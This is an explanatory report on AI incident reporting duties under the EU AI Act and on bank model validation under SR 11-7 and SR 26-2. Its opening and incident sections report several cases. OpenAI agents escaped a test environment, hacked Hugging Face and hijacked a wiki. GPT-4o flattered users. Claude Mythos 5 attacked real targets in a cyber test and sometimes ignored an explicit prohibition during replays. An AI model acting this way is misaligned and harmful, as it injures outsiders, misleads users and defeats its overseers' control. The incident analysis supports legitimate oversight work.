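An incident in July 2026 raised the question of whether the duty to report serious incidents covers tests. OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether the Act required it to. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market and that Article 55(1)(c) is tied to market access. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026)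 argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to call for better rules on sharing information. It notes that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption is easier to invoke for the unreleased model.

OpenAI later filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty the report fell under. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, and the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that has no concrete consequence.

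### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, the company concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

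Before release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But results on the fixed tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest answers. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

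The user trial was a poor check on this fault. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials use the same kind of rating, so a model that has learned to please raters will do well in them. The credit vendor would make the same mistake if it adjusted its prompt until loan officers made fewer corrections and then presented the low correction rate as proof of accuracy.

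OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to list known limitations when it announced updates.

No reporting duty applied in April 2025. Under today's rules, Article 73 would be unlikely to cover a general chatbot, so any duty to report would fall under Article 55, if GPT-4o counted as a model with systemic risk. Serious harm to mental health can qualify as a serious incident. A newspaper article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update. But OpenAI's account mentions safety concerns without documenting an injury, and on those facts the update would probably not have been reportable. To show that the update harmed a particular user, an investigator would need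 that person's conversations and some evidence that the earlier version would have answered differently.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August 2025, faults in the servers and software that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives most of the timeline, and *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's public status page, gives the end.

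| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault starts to send about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers |
| Early August | Users start to report worse answers |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults begin, one of which puts stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers |
| 29 August | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads its traffic makes the routing fault worse, and complaints jump |
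| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2–4 September | Anthropic removes the character fault and corrects the routing |
| 12 September | It reverses the third fault on the last model where users had reported it |
| 17 September | It declares the incident resolved |

User complaints were the first sign of the decline, but for weeks Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual complaints, and it began investigating only in late August. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared.

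A fault this rare is hard to find by testing. Suppose a request sent to the wrong server has a 30% chance of a bad answer instead of 10%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. Anthropic would have to grade about 220,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the error rate would be 13.2%, and about 600 answers would be enough.

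The errors also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same exchange tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server. If a credit vendor had been renting the model, one of its client banks could have received many bad drafts and another none. The model name in the vendor's logs would have been the same before and after 5 August, so a check for version changes would have found nothing.

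Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and committing to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. A test on a separate, correctly configured server cannot reveal a routing fault. The company also added a check for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

The faults were clearly malfunctions as the Commission defines the term, but Anthropic's account describes no harm of the kinds listed in Article 3(49), so the developer would probably not have had to report them. If the faults had led a bank to wrongly refuse a few loans, the vendor would probably not have had to report them either, unless the errors mainly affected a protected group. The vendor could still have had a duty under Article 20 to correct the assistant.

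### Replaying a run from its records

On 28 July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AISI's security team used network monitoring to spot unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour and then reviewed the stored transcripts. They had run the test 122 times with several models, and found that in 10 of those runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

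AISI then used the transcripts for experiments. During a long task, a model's software periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. Järviniemi and colleagues created such a summary for the moment just before a key action by Claude Mythos 5, changed particular facts in it, and let the model continue from there. A simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses to the model's commands, so the model's actions could not affect anyone outside.

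This method let the investigators test explanations that the transcript alone could not settle. The model had written that its targets were simulated, so it might have stopped if told they were real. The investigators added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the targets were real and outside the task, but the model continued in every sample, so a lack of information doesn't explain its conduct. When they also added an explicit prohibition, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate of ignoring the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

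Replays have their own weaknesses. The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which nobody can fully verify.

The credit vendor could use the same approach on a smaller scale. To find out why the assistant turned an income of €2,850 into €3,850, the vendor could rerun the logged case 100 times unchanged, 100 times without the second payslip and 100 times with a different prompt. A large difference between the error rates would point to the cause, provided the vendor still had the same model version.

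Other people could check the analysis because the records existed. Anthropic studied the same transcripts independently, and AISI was sharing them with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group worked from redacted copies. A bank and its vendor could divide access to loan files similarly.

AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in cyber tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is also adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

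Article 73 would not have applied, because a British research body was testing a model's hacking ability and nobody was using a high-risk system. Under Article 55, Anthropic might have had to consider reporting the incident. It already offered Mythos 5 to invited customers, so it would have found it harder to rely on the exemption for testing before release. But AISI (2026) found no real-world harm, so the incident was probably not reportable unless the attempts themselves counted as a serious cybersecurity breach.

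### Why incident reports do not give a failure rate

The four published cases explain much about how failures happen. A company can train on the same signal that it later uses as a test, and a harmless-looking change in traffic can make a small fault much worse. But a bank can't use these cases to estimate how likely such failures are, because companies choose which failures to publish, and those that look hardest find the most. Two vendors that each had 15 incidents over the same number of drafts would report 12 and three if the first detected 80% of its incidents and the second 20%.

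Compulsory reports will have the same problem, and the harm threshold will also keep most malfunctions out of the count. Developers of general-purpose models may group similar incidents in one report, according to act legal. Public databases, by contrast, can count the same event twice. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries for the Hugging Face break-in, dated a week apart: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic directly how many incidents they had had and where the EU was affected.

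A rate can be calculated when the set of records is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was used in 43 runs and accounted for nine of the ten runs with unauthorised action. That is 21% of its runs, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 35%. This rate applies to one challenge with open internet access and the model's safeguards switched off. When AISI ran 100 different simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of a forbidden attack in 60% of samples, so the rate depends heavily on the setting.

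The number of incidents a company finds depends on how it searches its records, even when those records are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an automated search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude gained access to outsiders' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which Anthropic found only while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. A supervisor comparing incident reports from two credit vendors would therefore need to know how many drafts each vendor produced, how many it checked and how it searched the rest.

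## Independent validation in banks under SR 11-7

In SR 11-7, US bank supervisors expected people with no part in building or using a model to check it before the bank relied on it and for as long as it stayed in use. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the vendor of a credit assistant checks its own file. Validators still use the concepts in SR 11-7, although the agencies replaced the letter in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) also withdrew its own version, OCC 2011-12, and the examiners' handbook on model risk.

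### How guidance became a standard

By 2011 banks were using models to approve loans, value securities and calculate how much capital they needed, and new capital rules had encouraged this. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the text attached to SR 11-7, was a response to the risk that a bank could lose money through decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The OCC's 2000 guidance dealt mainly with validation. The 2011 guidance also covered development, use and governance, and the Federal Reserve's cover letter describes this wider scope as the most important change. The agencies never mention the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but they warn that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times.

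Banks had a practical reason to follow SR 11-7 even though it had no legal force. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, complains that examiners could raise concerns about a bank's model governance even when no model had caused harm. A lender without a bank charter would normally face scrutiny only for breaking a law. Banks spent heavily on regular validation cycles, documentation and separate validation departments, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Orrick also reports complaints that the guidance was working more like a rulebook than its drafters intended, especially at small banks.

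It helped that many banks already did much of what the letter described. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Risk.net, argues that supervisors let industry practice mature and then codified it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017, and in 2021 the OCC told its examiners that AI tools could fall under it. Other countries issued similar documents, including the UK's SS3/18, according to *What Is SR 11-7?* by the software company MathWorks. The guidance also affected software vendors, because banks had to ask them for evidence.

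### What counts as a model

SR 11-7 defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs may rest partly or wholly on expert judgement, as long as the output is quantitative.

A scorecard that estimates an applicant's chance of default at 5% is plainly a model. The credit assistant is harder to classify because it produces text. The Consumer Bankers Association doubts that generated text is a quantitative estimate, even though a language model calculates probabilities to produce it. The assistant's drafts contain a repayment ratio, but a calculator computes it. If the vendor added a risk grade to each draft, the assistant would much more clearly be a model.

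Risk.net's *Risk Management* page reports that of 13 banks it canvassed in spring 2026, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, based the decision on risk. Most banks had classed Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, as a productivity tool and skipped validation. Skipping validation is easier to defend for a tool that tidies emails than for one that describes a borrower's income. Even if the second tool fell outside SR 11-7's definition of a model, a footnote called for a rigorous control process for such qualitative methods.

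### Who may challenge a model

The central idea of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, which means critical review by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date of the credit assistant has the wrong incentive. A good statistician who has never read a mortgage file may miss what matters in a draft, and even an ideal reviewer achieves little if managers can ignore the report. The agencies suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model, which would be hard to find in a department that had approved everything for ten years.

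A bank may hire outside validators, provided someone inside can understand and evaluate their work. Singapore has tried outside testing of language-model applications. The ground rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required the tester to come from a different organisation than the builder or user, and to test the whole application as well as the underlying model. For one of the case studies (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), Standard Chartered submitted a tool that drafts emails to clients. The accounting firm PwC was the independent tester, according to PwC UK. An outside tester is separate from the developers, but can influence the launch only if the bank allows it.

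Validators have also begun to use AI agents to read documents, run tests and draft findings. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) states that an agent must never have authority to waive a test or approve a model. It also points out that a comparison with purely manual work overstates the agent's contribution. Much of the improvement may come from digitizing the evidence and running ordinary automated tests, and an agent can be credited for repeating a discrepancy that those tests had already reported.

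### Validation of an ordinary credit model

SR 11-7 divides validation into three elements. One is evaluating conceptual soundness, in which a validator examines the model's design, the theory behind it and the data its developers used. If a scorecard gives higher scores to people with more debt, the developers have to explain why.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still runs correctly and suits current conditions. It includes benchmarking, which compares the model with another model or data source, and a review of overrides, in which staff reject or alter the model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, suggest that the model needs revision. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened.

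A bank should validate each model before first use, review it at least once a year and validate material changes. If a validator finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed.

### When 70 borrowers default instead of 50

Suppose a scorecard puts 1,000 loans in a band with a predicted default rate of 5% over the first year, and 70 borrowers default. The expected number is 50. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

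√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9,

so the result is (70 − 50)/6.9 = 2.9 standard errors above expectation. A correct model would produce 70 or more defaults only about three times in 1,000.

The validator first checks the data. The bank may have changed its definition of default, counted 15 months of payments instead of 12, or put some loans in the wrong band. The loans must also come from a period that the developers did not use to build the scorecard.

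The validator next questions the assumption that loans default independently, because a recession or a factory closure can push many borrowers into default together. A correlation of only 0.005 between any two loans multiplies the variance by 1 + 999 × 0.005, or about six. The standard deviation rises to 16.9, and the 70 defaults are then only 1.2 standard errors above the prediction. The other bands can help identify the cause. If defaults are 40% above prediction in every band, the economy is a likely cause. If the other bands match their predictions, the validator should suspect the model's treatment of these borrowers.

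Suppose they are on target. The validator then splits the 1,000 loans by features that the scorecard ignores and finds this:

| How the loan arrived | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank branch | 600 | 30 | 30 |
| Outside broker | 400 | 20 | 40 |

The scorecard appears to omit something about brokered loans. The validator may have tried several splits before finding this one, so the finding needs to be confirmed on another year's loans. Meanwhile, the report goes to managers with the authority to send brokered applications to a senior officer or raise the band's predicted rate. The observed 7% has a 95% interval from 5.4% to 8.6%. Under SR 11-7 such adjustments should be conservative, so a figure near the top of that range would be reasonable. Someone independent should review the change. If the developers then add a broker variable, the bank should compare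 the old and new versions side by side against actual defaults before it switches.

All this requires at least a year of payment data. For models with long horizons, the agencies recommended early-warning measures, such as the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months. These do not replace the full comparison. The bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

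### The inventory and the file

A validator can only challenge models that the bank knows it has, so banks were expected under SR 11-7 to keep a firm-wide inventory. It was to include each model's purpose, restrictions, inputs and components, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and the period for which the model should remain valid. A variation that needed its own validation was to have its own entry.

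The documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. A bank could test this by giving it to an analyst in another department. For the credit assistant, the analyst would need the exact model version, the instructions and settings, a description of the document reader and a list of known weaknesses. The analyst could then explain how the parts fit together, but not why the language model called one income "regular" and a similar one "irregular".

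### A language model has no theory to inspect

A head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model," meaning a general model like the one beneath Copilot. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, agrees that such models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense. He still wants banks to classify both the generative system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before use to identify their weaknesses. The two positions are closer than they sound if a bank validates a credit assistant for one job, without settling what the underlying model might do elsewhere.

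*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Wells Fargo employees, describes how to validate generative AI models under SR 11-7. Validators review the developers' choices instead of inspecting a theory behind the model. They read the research on the underlying model, ask why the developers picked it, and examine the prompt, the settings and the amount of text the model can take in. They also ask whether a simpler method would do, such as using ordinary software to copy an income figure.

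The validators can also trace each statement in a draft to a line in the applicant's documents. This tracing explains individual outputs, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that explaining a generative model's behaviour as a whole is much harder and needs considerable research. A sensible design is weaker evidence than a sound theory, because a theory gives some reason to expect good results on untested cases.

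Published work of this kind describes many methods but reports few results. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no test of a working bank application. Sharma says his recommendation rests on testing, but he kept the results confidential. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) draws on the consultancy Prometeia's work for financial institutions but gives no error rates. Outsiders can therefore judge whether these methods make sense but have little evidence of how many faults the methods catch.

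### A draft has no single outcome

A bank can check a scorecard's predicted default rate by counting defaults twelve months later, but no later event shows whether a language model wrote a good page about a borrower. Validators usually score the model's drafts against a reference set instead. Senior loan officers might take 300 old applications and list ten facts that a good draft about each should contain. If the model includes 2,820 of the 3,000 facts, it scores 94% for completeness. Validators can score invented facts, clarity and relevance separately.

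Such a reference set measures how closely a draft agrees with the officers who made the set. If they have always undervalued freelance income, a draft that also undervalues it gets a perfect score. Reference sets are also expensive, and Payzun and colleagues note that a new system has few known failures to include in one. They want reports to show the worst failures and the results by category as well as the average.

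To cover more drafts, validators use automatic checks, including other language models as graders. In one method that Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe, a program tests whether each passage of the output contradicts its source. Another has the model answer the same request several times and treats differences between the answers as a sign of fabrication, so it misses errors the model repeats every time, such as misreading a payslip in the same way. A third generates questions about the main facts in a draft and compares independent answers with the original. All of these checks still need people to mark a sample. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI chatbot* (2025), the outside tester combined a model grader, computational text measures and expert review for this kind of testing.

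A validator can do a partial outcomes analysis by reducing the text to categories. Suppose that among 1,000 approved borrowers, the drafts called 800 incomes stable and 200 irregular. After a year, 32 of the first group (4%) and 18 of the second (9%) have defaulted. The five-point gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is fair evidence that the wording helps predict default. Officers may have refused the worst applicants with irregular incomes, so the gap among all applicants could be larger. The analysis cannot detect a wrong debt figure in an otherwise sensible draft, and the vendor may replace the model before the year is up.

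Some validators put more weight on whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times under each condition. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical answers every time, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so in 12.5% of runs. They conclude that large models are unsuitable for regulated work that requires consistency.

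That conclusion goes too far. Sixteen identical answers are compatible with a true consistency rate as low as about 81%, and a model can be consistently wrong. Thinking Machines made an even larger model fully repeatable by changing its serving software, so size cannot be the whole explanation. SR 11-7 called for banks to understand a model's uncertainty and account for it, but did not require identical text. When exact replication is impossible, Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend measuring how much the meaning of the output varies, and a change in meaning would matter more to an applicant than a change in word order.

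### Agreement between models can hide errors

The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a close match with a benchmark could give false comfort. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) shows how large this problem can be for language models. Benchmarking looks well suited to them because a validator can give the same documents to four models and read only the cases where they disagree, but this leaves any errors the models share unread.

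Gun had four models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical debt covenants, which are limits in a loan contract such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. In the simplest case, for an extracted amount, the output of model *a* is

*z*ₐ = *y* + *c* + *e*ₐ,

where *y* is the correct value, *c* an error that all the models share and *e*ₐ the model's own error. When the validator subtracts the output of model *b*, both *y* and *c* cancel, which leaves *e*ₐ − *e*_b. However large the shared error is, it has no effect on the disagreement.

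To see this in practice, Gun changed one rule that all four models followed, so that loan contracts attached to the reports also counted. The share of reports in which each model found a covenant rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. An estimated 5% of the reports in which all four models had found nothing did contain a covenant limit. All 16 misses in the sample came from the shared rules, such as which passages the models received.

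The credit assistant has the same weakness. If the document reader turns a smudged €2,850 into €3,850, four language models will give the same wrong income. The validator therefore has to check some unanimous cases against the original payslips. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, HKMA (2025), plans more trials of what it calls "A.I. vs A.I.", in which banks use AI to help manage AI. Shared inputs would be worth testing in those trials.

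A benchmark that works differently is less likely to share the model's errors. In *FormaFin* (2026), a small language model translates each debt covenant into a formula, and a program compares the formula's result with another model's answer. This check caught 98.0% to 99.7% of the errors made by open models and 95.6% of those made by a leading proprietary one. Even when the model under test was right only 24.1% of the time, 99.0% of the answers the check accepted were correct. Its false-alarm rate was about 5%.

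A bank could use the same principle to recalculate every repayment ratio in the assistant's drafts. That would catch the officer's failure to update the ratio after correcting the income. But no formula can determine whether a borrower's job is secure, so the method leaves the most subjective part of the draft unchecked.

### Vendors that withhold data and change the model

SR 11-7 told banks to validate models they bought by the same principles as their own. The vendor should explain the design, supply test results and state the product's limitations. The bank should find out what data the vendor used and whether it resembles the bank's customers. The Consumer Bankers Association says that obtaining even part of this information for an AI model can be difficult, particularly for a small bank dealing with a large vendor. *Responsible Innovation* (2025) notes that pretrained models from third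 parties give users little information about their training data or internal workings. The credit vendor may not have this information either, because it rents the model from another company.

When a model's code and details are secret, the agencies advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. A validator could take 200 applications, raise each income by €50 and see whether any draft becomes less favourable. A language model's output can vary even when the input stays the same, so the validator should also rerun the 200 original applications. If nine drafts become less favourable with the higher income and eight do with no change, the nine are not evidence of a problem with income. The validator can run this kind of test without the vendor's cooperation, but it covers only the changes that the validator thought of.

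An annual review is too infrequent for a model that changes every quarter, since three of the four versions would go into use without review. Payzun and colleagues treat any new model, prompt, document-search component or safety filter as a controlled change that should trigger tests on previously accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. SR 11-7 also called for a contingency plan in case a vendor disappears or stops supporting a product. For the credit assistant, the plan might be a second language model that the bank has already tested, or enough trained officers to write the assessments by hand.

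The Consumer Bankers Association wants regulators to use their power to examine vendors more often, especially those that refuse to give banks information. This would benefit its members by moving work from banks to regulators and vendors. But one thorough examination of a widely used model would probably produce better evidence than hundreds of banks sending the same questionnaire. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own applicants.

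### One model with many uses

A bank normally builds a scorecard for one decision, but it can use a single language model to summarise complaints, search policies and draft credit assessments. *Risk Management* reports that banks face hundreds if not thousands of new applications. If validating each took one person three weeks, 400 applications would occupy about 26 people for a year. Few banks will pay for that, so most need to rank uses by the harm an error could do. Payzun and colleagues distinguish between an internal assistant, a policy search tool, a customer chatbot and a system that supports creditworthiness assessment, and expect different evidence for each.

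Limits on use keep a model within the job the bank validated. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest locking the software to one approved task, restricting access to trained staff and recording interactions to detect misuse. Sharma suggests restricting staff to a library of approved prompts. The bank then loses some of the flexibility that made a general model attractive. Locking the software also doesn't stop an officer from pasting a payslip into another chatbot.

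Human review is the substitute banks rely on most. Sharma calls it "the single most important control" against risks such as hallucination. But Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more.

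A validator can measure how well officers catch errors by planting some in drafts for invented applications. If officers catch 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. At that rate, a bank with 50,000 applications a year would still miss about 300 faulty assessments if 2% of real drafts contained a material error. Officers who know about the exercise will read more carefully, so the real catch rate may be lower.

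Loan officers' opinions of the tool are weaker evidence. In Hong Kong's first bank trials, 86% of users rated the generative AI system positively, according to Marketing-Interactive. But the Federal Reserve and OCC noted in 2011 that users seldom challenge a model whose results suit them, and a loan officer has a reason to like an assistant that saves time.

### Bank validation and the EU file

SR 11-7 validation and the EU technical file can cover the same credit assistant, but different people do the checking.

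| | Validation under SR 11-7 | Self-assessed EU file |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Bank staff or contractors independent of development and use; internal audit checks their work, and examiners may read it | The vendor; the supervisor may ask for the file later |
| Against what | The bank's own purpose, data and limits, and later outcomes where they exist | The Act's requirements, with metrics and thresholds that the vendor chose |
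| How often | Before first use, at least once a year, and after material changes | Before release and after a substantial modification, with monitoring in between |
| If the work is poor | Criticism from examiners; the bank may restrict or reject the model | Fines, and an order to correct or withdraw the product |

A good validation report is better evidence of whether the assistant works for a particular bank's applicants than the EU vendor's documentation is, because the validators did not build the product and can test it on the bank's own files. But they are still employees or contractors of a bank that may want the tool. The bank could also often avoid validating a language model by deciding that it did not count as a model. The EU vendor cannot opt out in this way once its product is high-risk.

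SR 11-7 and the EU AI Act also protect different parties. SR 11-7 concerns harm to the bank, such as financial loss or damage to its reputation, and does not require a comparison between groups of applicants. US banks have to look to anti-discrimination law for that. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add fairness tests to their version of conceptual soundness. A validator who followed only SR 11-7, however, could approve an assistant that was accurate overall but much less accurate for self-employed people. The vendor has to report accuracy for specific groups in the EU file.

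A bank that lends in both the US and the EU could ask in its contract for the vendor's technical documentation under the EU AI Act, which contains much of the development evidence that banks were told to obtain under SR 11-7. The vendor has no clear duty to give a customer all of this documentation, so the bank could offer in exchange its validation results for the vendor's monitoring under Article 72.

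## Bank supervision of language models since SR 11-7 was replaced

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators withdrew SR 11-7 and issued shorter guidance that excludes language models (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC). A US bank that buys the credit assistant may still validate it, but no federal guidance now describes how. Since September, supervisors have published two guides that deal with such systems, both for examiners.

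### Looser expectations for ordinary models

For scorecards and other conventional models, the agencies kept the main ideas of SR 11-7, including effective challenge and outcomes analysis, but relaxed most of its specific expectations.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | A *complex* method of that kind; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them do not count |
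| Validation | Before first use, with a review at least once a year | Generally before first use; later timing depends on the model |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", with no test of adequacy |
| Inventory of models | Expected across the whole firm | Described as common industry practice |
| Falling short | Could bring criticism from examiners | Brings no criticism in itself |
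| Language models | Covered only if their output counted as a quantitative estimate | Out of scope |

How much oversight a model needs now depends on its materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure (how much its output affects the bank's business). A scorecard that decides most of a bank's mortgages would rank high on both. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than identify the model and monitor for changes that would make it material. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it if the bank considers the model's limitations and sets suitable controls, such as limits on use.

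The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 has two sentences on documentation, which mention continuity of operations, tracking of recommendations and repair of faulty models as benefits of good records. A bank that keeps few records is in a stronger position than it was under SR 11-7. People who later rely on the bank's validation are worse off, because they cannot re-examine a test that the bank barely recorded.

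The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its scorecard therefore has to show why the omission was unsafe. This would be fairly easy if defaults had run 40% above prediction for three years and the bank had done nothing, but hard if the scorecard had performed well and only the paperwork was missing.

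The agencies aimed the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it can also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists what the agency rescinded when it replaced its earlier general guidance, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

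### What remains for systems outside the guidance

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI, including language models, from the guidance because they consider the technology "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The bank therefore has to choose and apply its own controls for the credit assistant.

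Lending law still applies. A US lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific reasons and must generally keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months. If an officer refused a loan because the assistant had invented a debt, the stated reason would be false whether or not the bank classified the assistant as a model.

The footnote is hard to apply to a product with several parts. The credit assistant's calculator only divides one number by another, so it is not a model under the new definition. Its document reader might be an older kind of AI that recognises characters without generating text, and the guidance covers non-generative AI models. The language model that writes the draft is out of scope. The guidance does not define generative AI, so it is less clear whether it covers a language model that a bank uses only to sort incomes into "stable" and "irregular".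 The technology is generative, but banks have long used ordinary statistical models for this task.

An excluded system can also affect one that the guidance covers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of a model's inputs contributes to its risk. Suppose a scorecard takes its income figures from the assistant, and an inflated income moves some applicants from a band with a 9% default rate to one with a 5% rate. If this happens to 30 of the 1,000 loans in the better band, the expected number of defaults rises from 50 to

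970 × 5% + 30 × 9% = 51.2.

Chance alone can easily move the count by seven in either direction, so an outcomes analysis of the scorecard would almost certainly miss the fault. To find it, a validator would have to compare the incomes with the payslips, which is a test of the assistant rather than the scorecard.

Parts of the new guidance would suit language models better than SR 11-7 did. For example, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for some models than evaluating a theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proposed roughly the same approach for generative models in 2025. A bank can use this approach for the credit assistant, but it cannot cite the guidance as covering the assistant.

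In April the agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, which is a formal call for public comment. In June, Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC supervises national banks, including most of the largest. On 4 November 2026 it published Bulletin 2026-54, which the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes as a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The OCC's list of such business includes credit decisions. According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because Bulletin 2026-13 already covers other systems. The framework therefore fills part of the gap left in April, but only for OCC examiners.

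The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Some components belong to more than one.

| Pillar | What it concerns | Applied to the credit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It drafts mortgage assessments and does nothing else |
| Risk | What follows if its output is wrong | A person loses a home purchase, or the bank makes a bad loan |
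| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | An officer checks each draft before signing |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive receives the monthly error figures |
| Resilience | How the bank detects failures and recovers from them | Officers can write assessments by hand |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Tests, records, vendor reviews and audits |

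Examiners are to judge an AI system by the possible consequences of its mistakes, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it. Its technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting.

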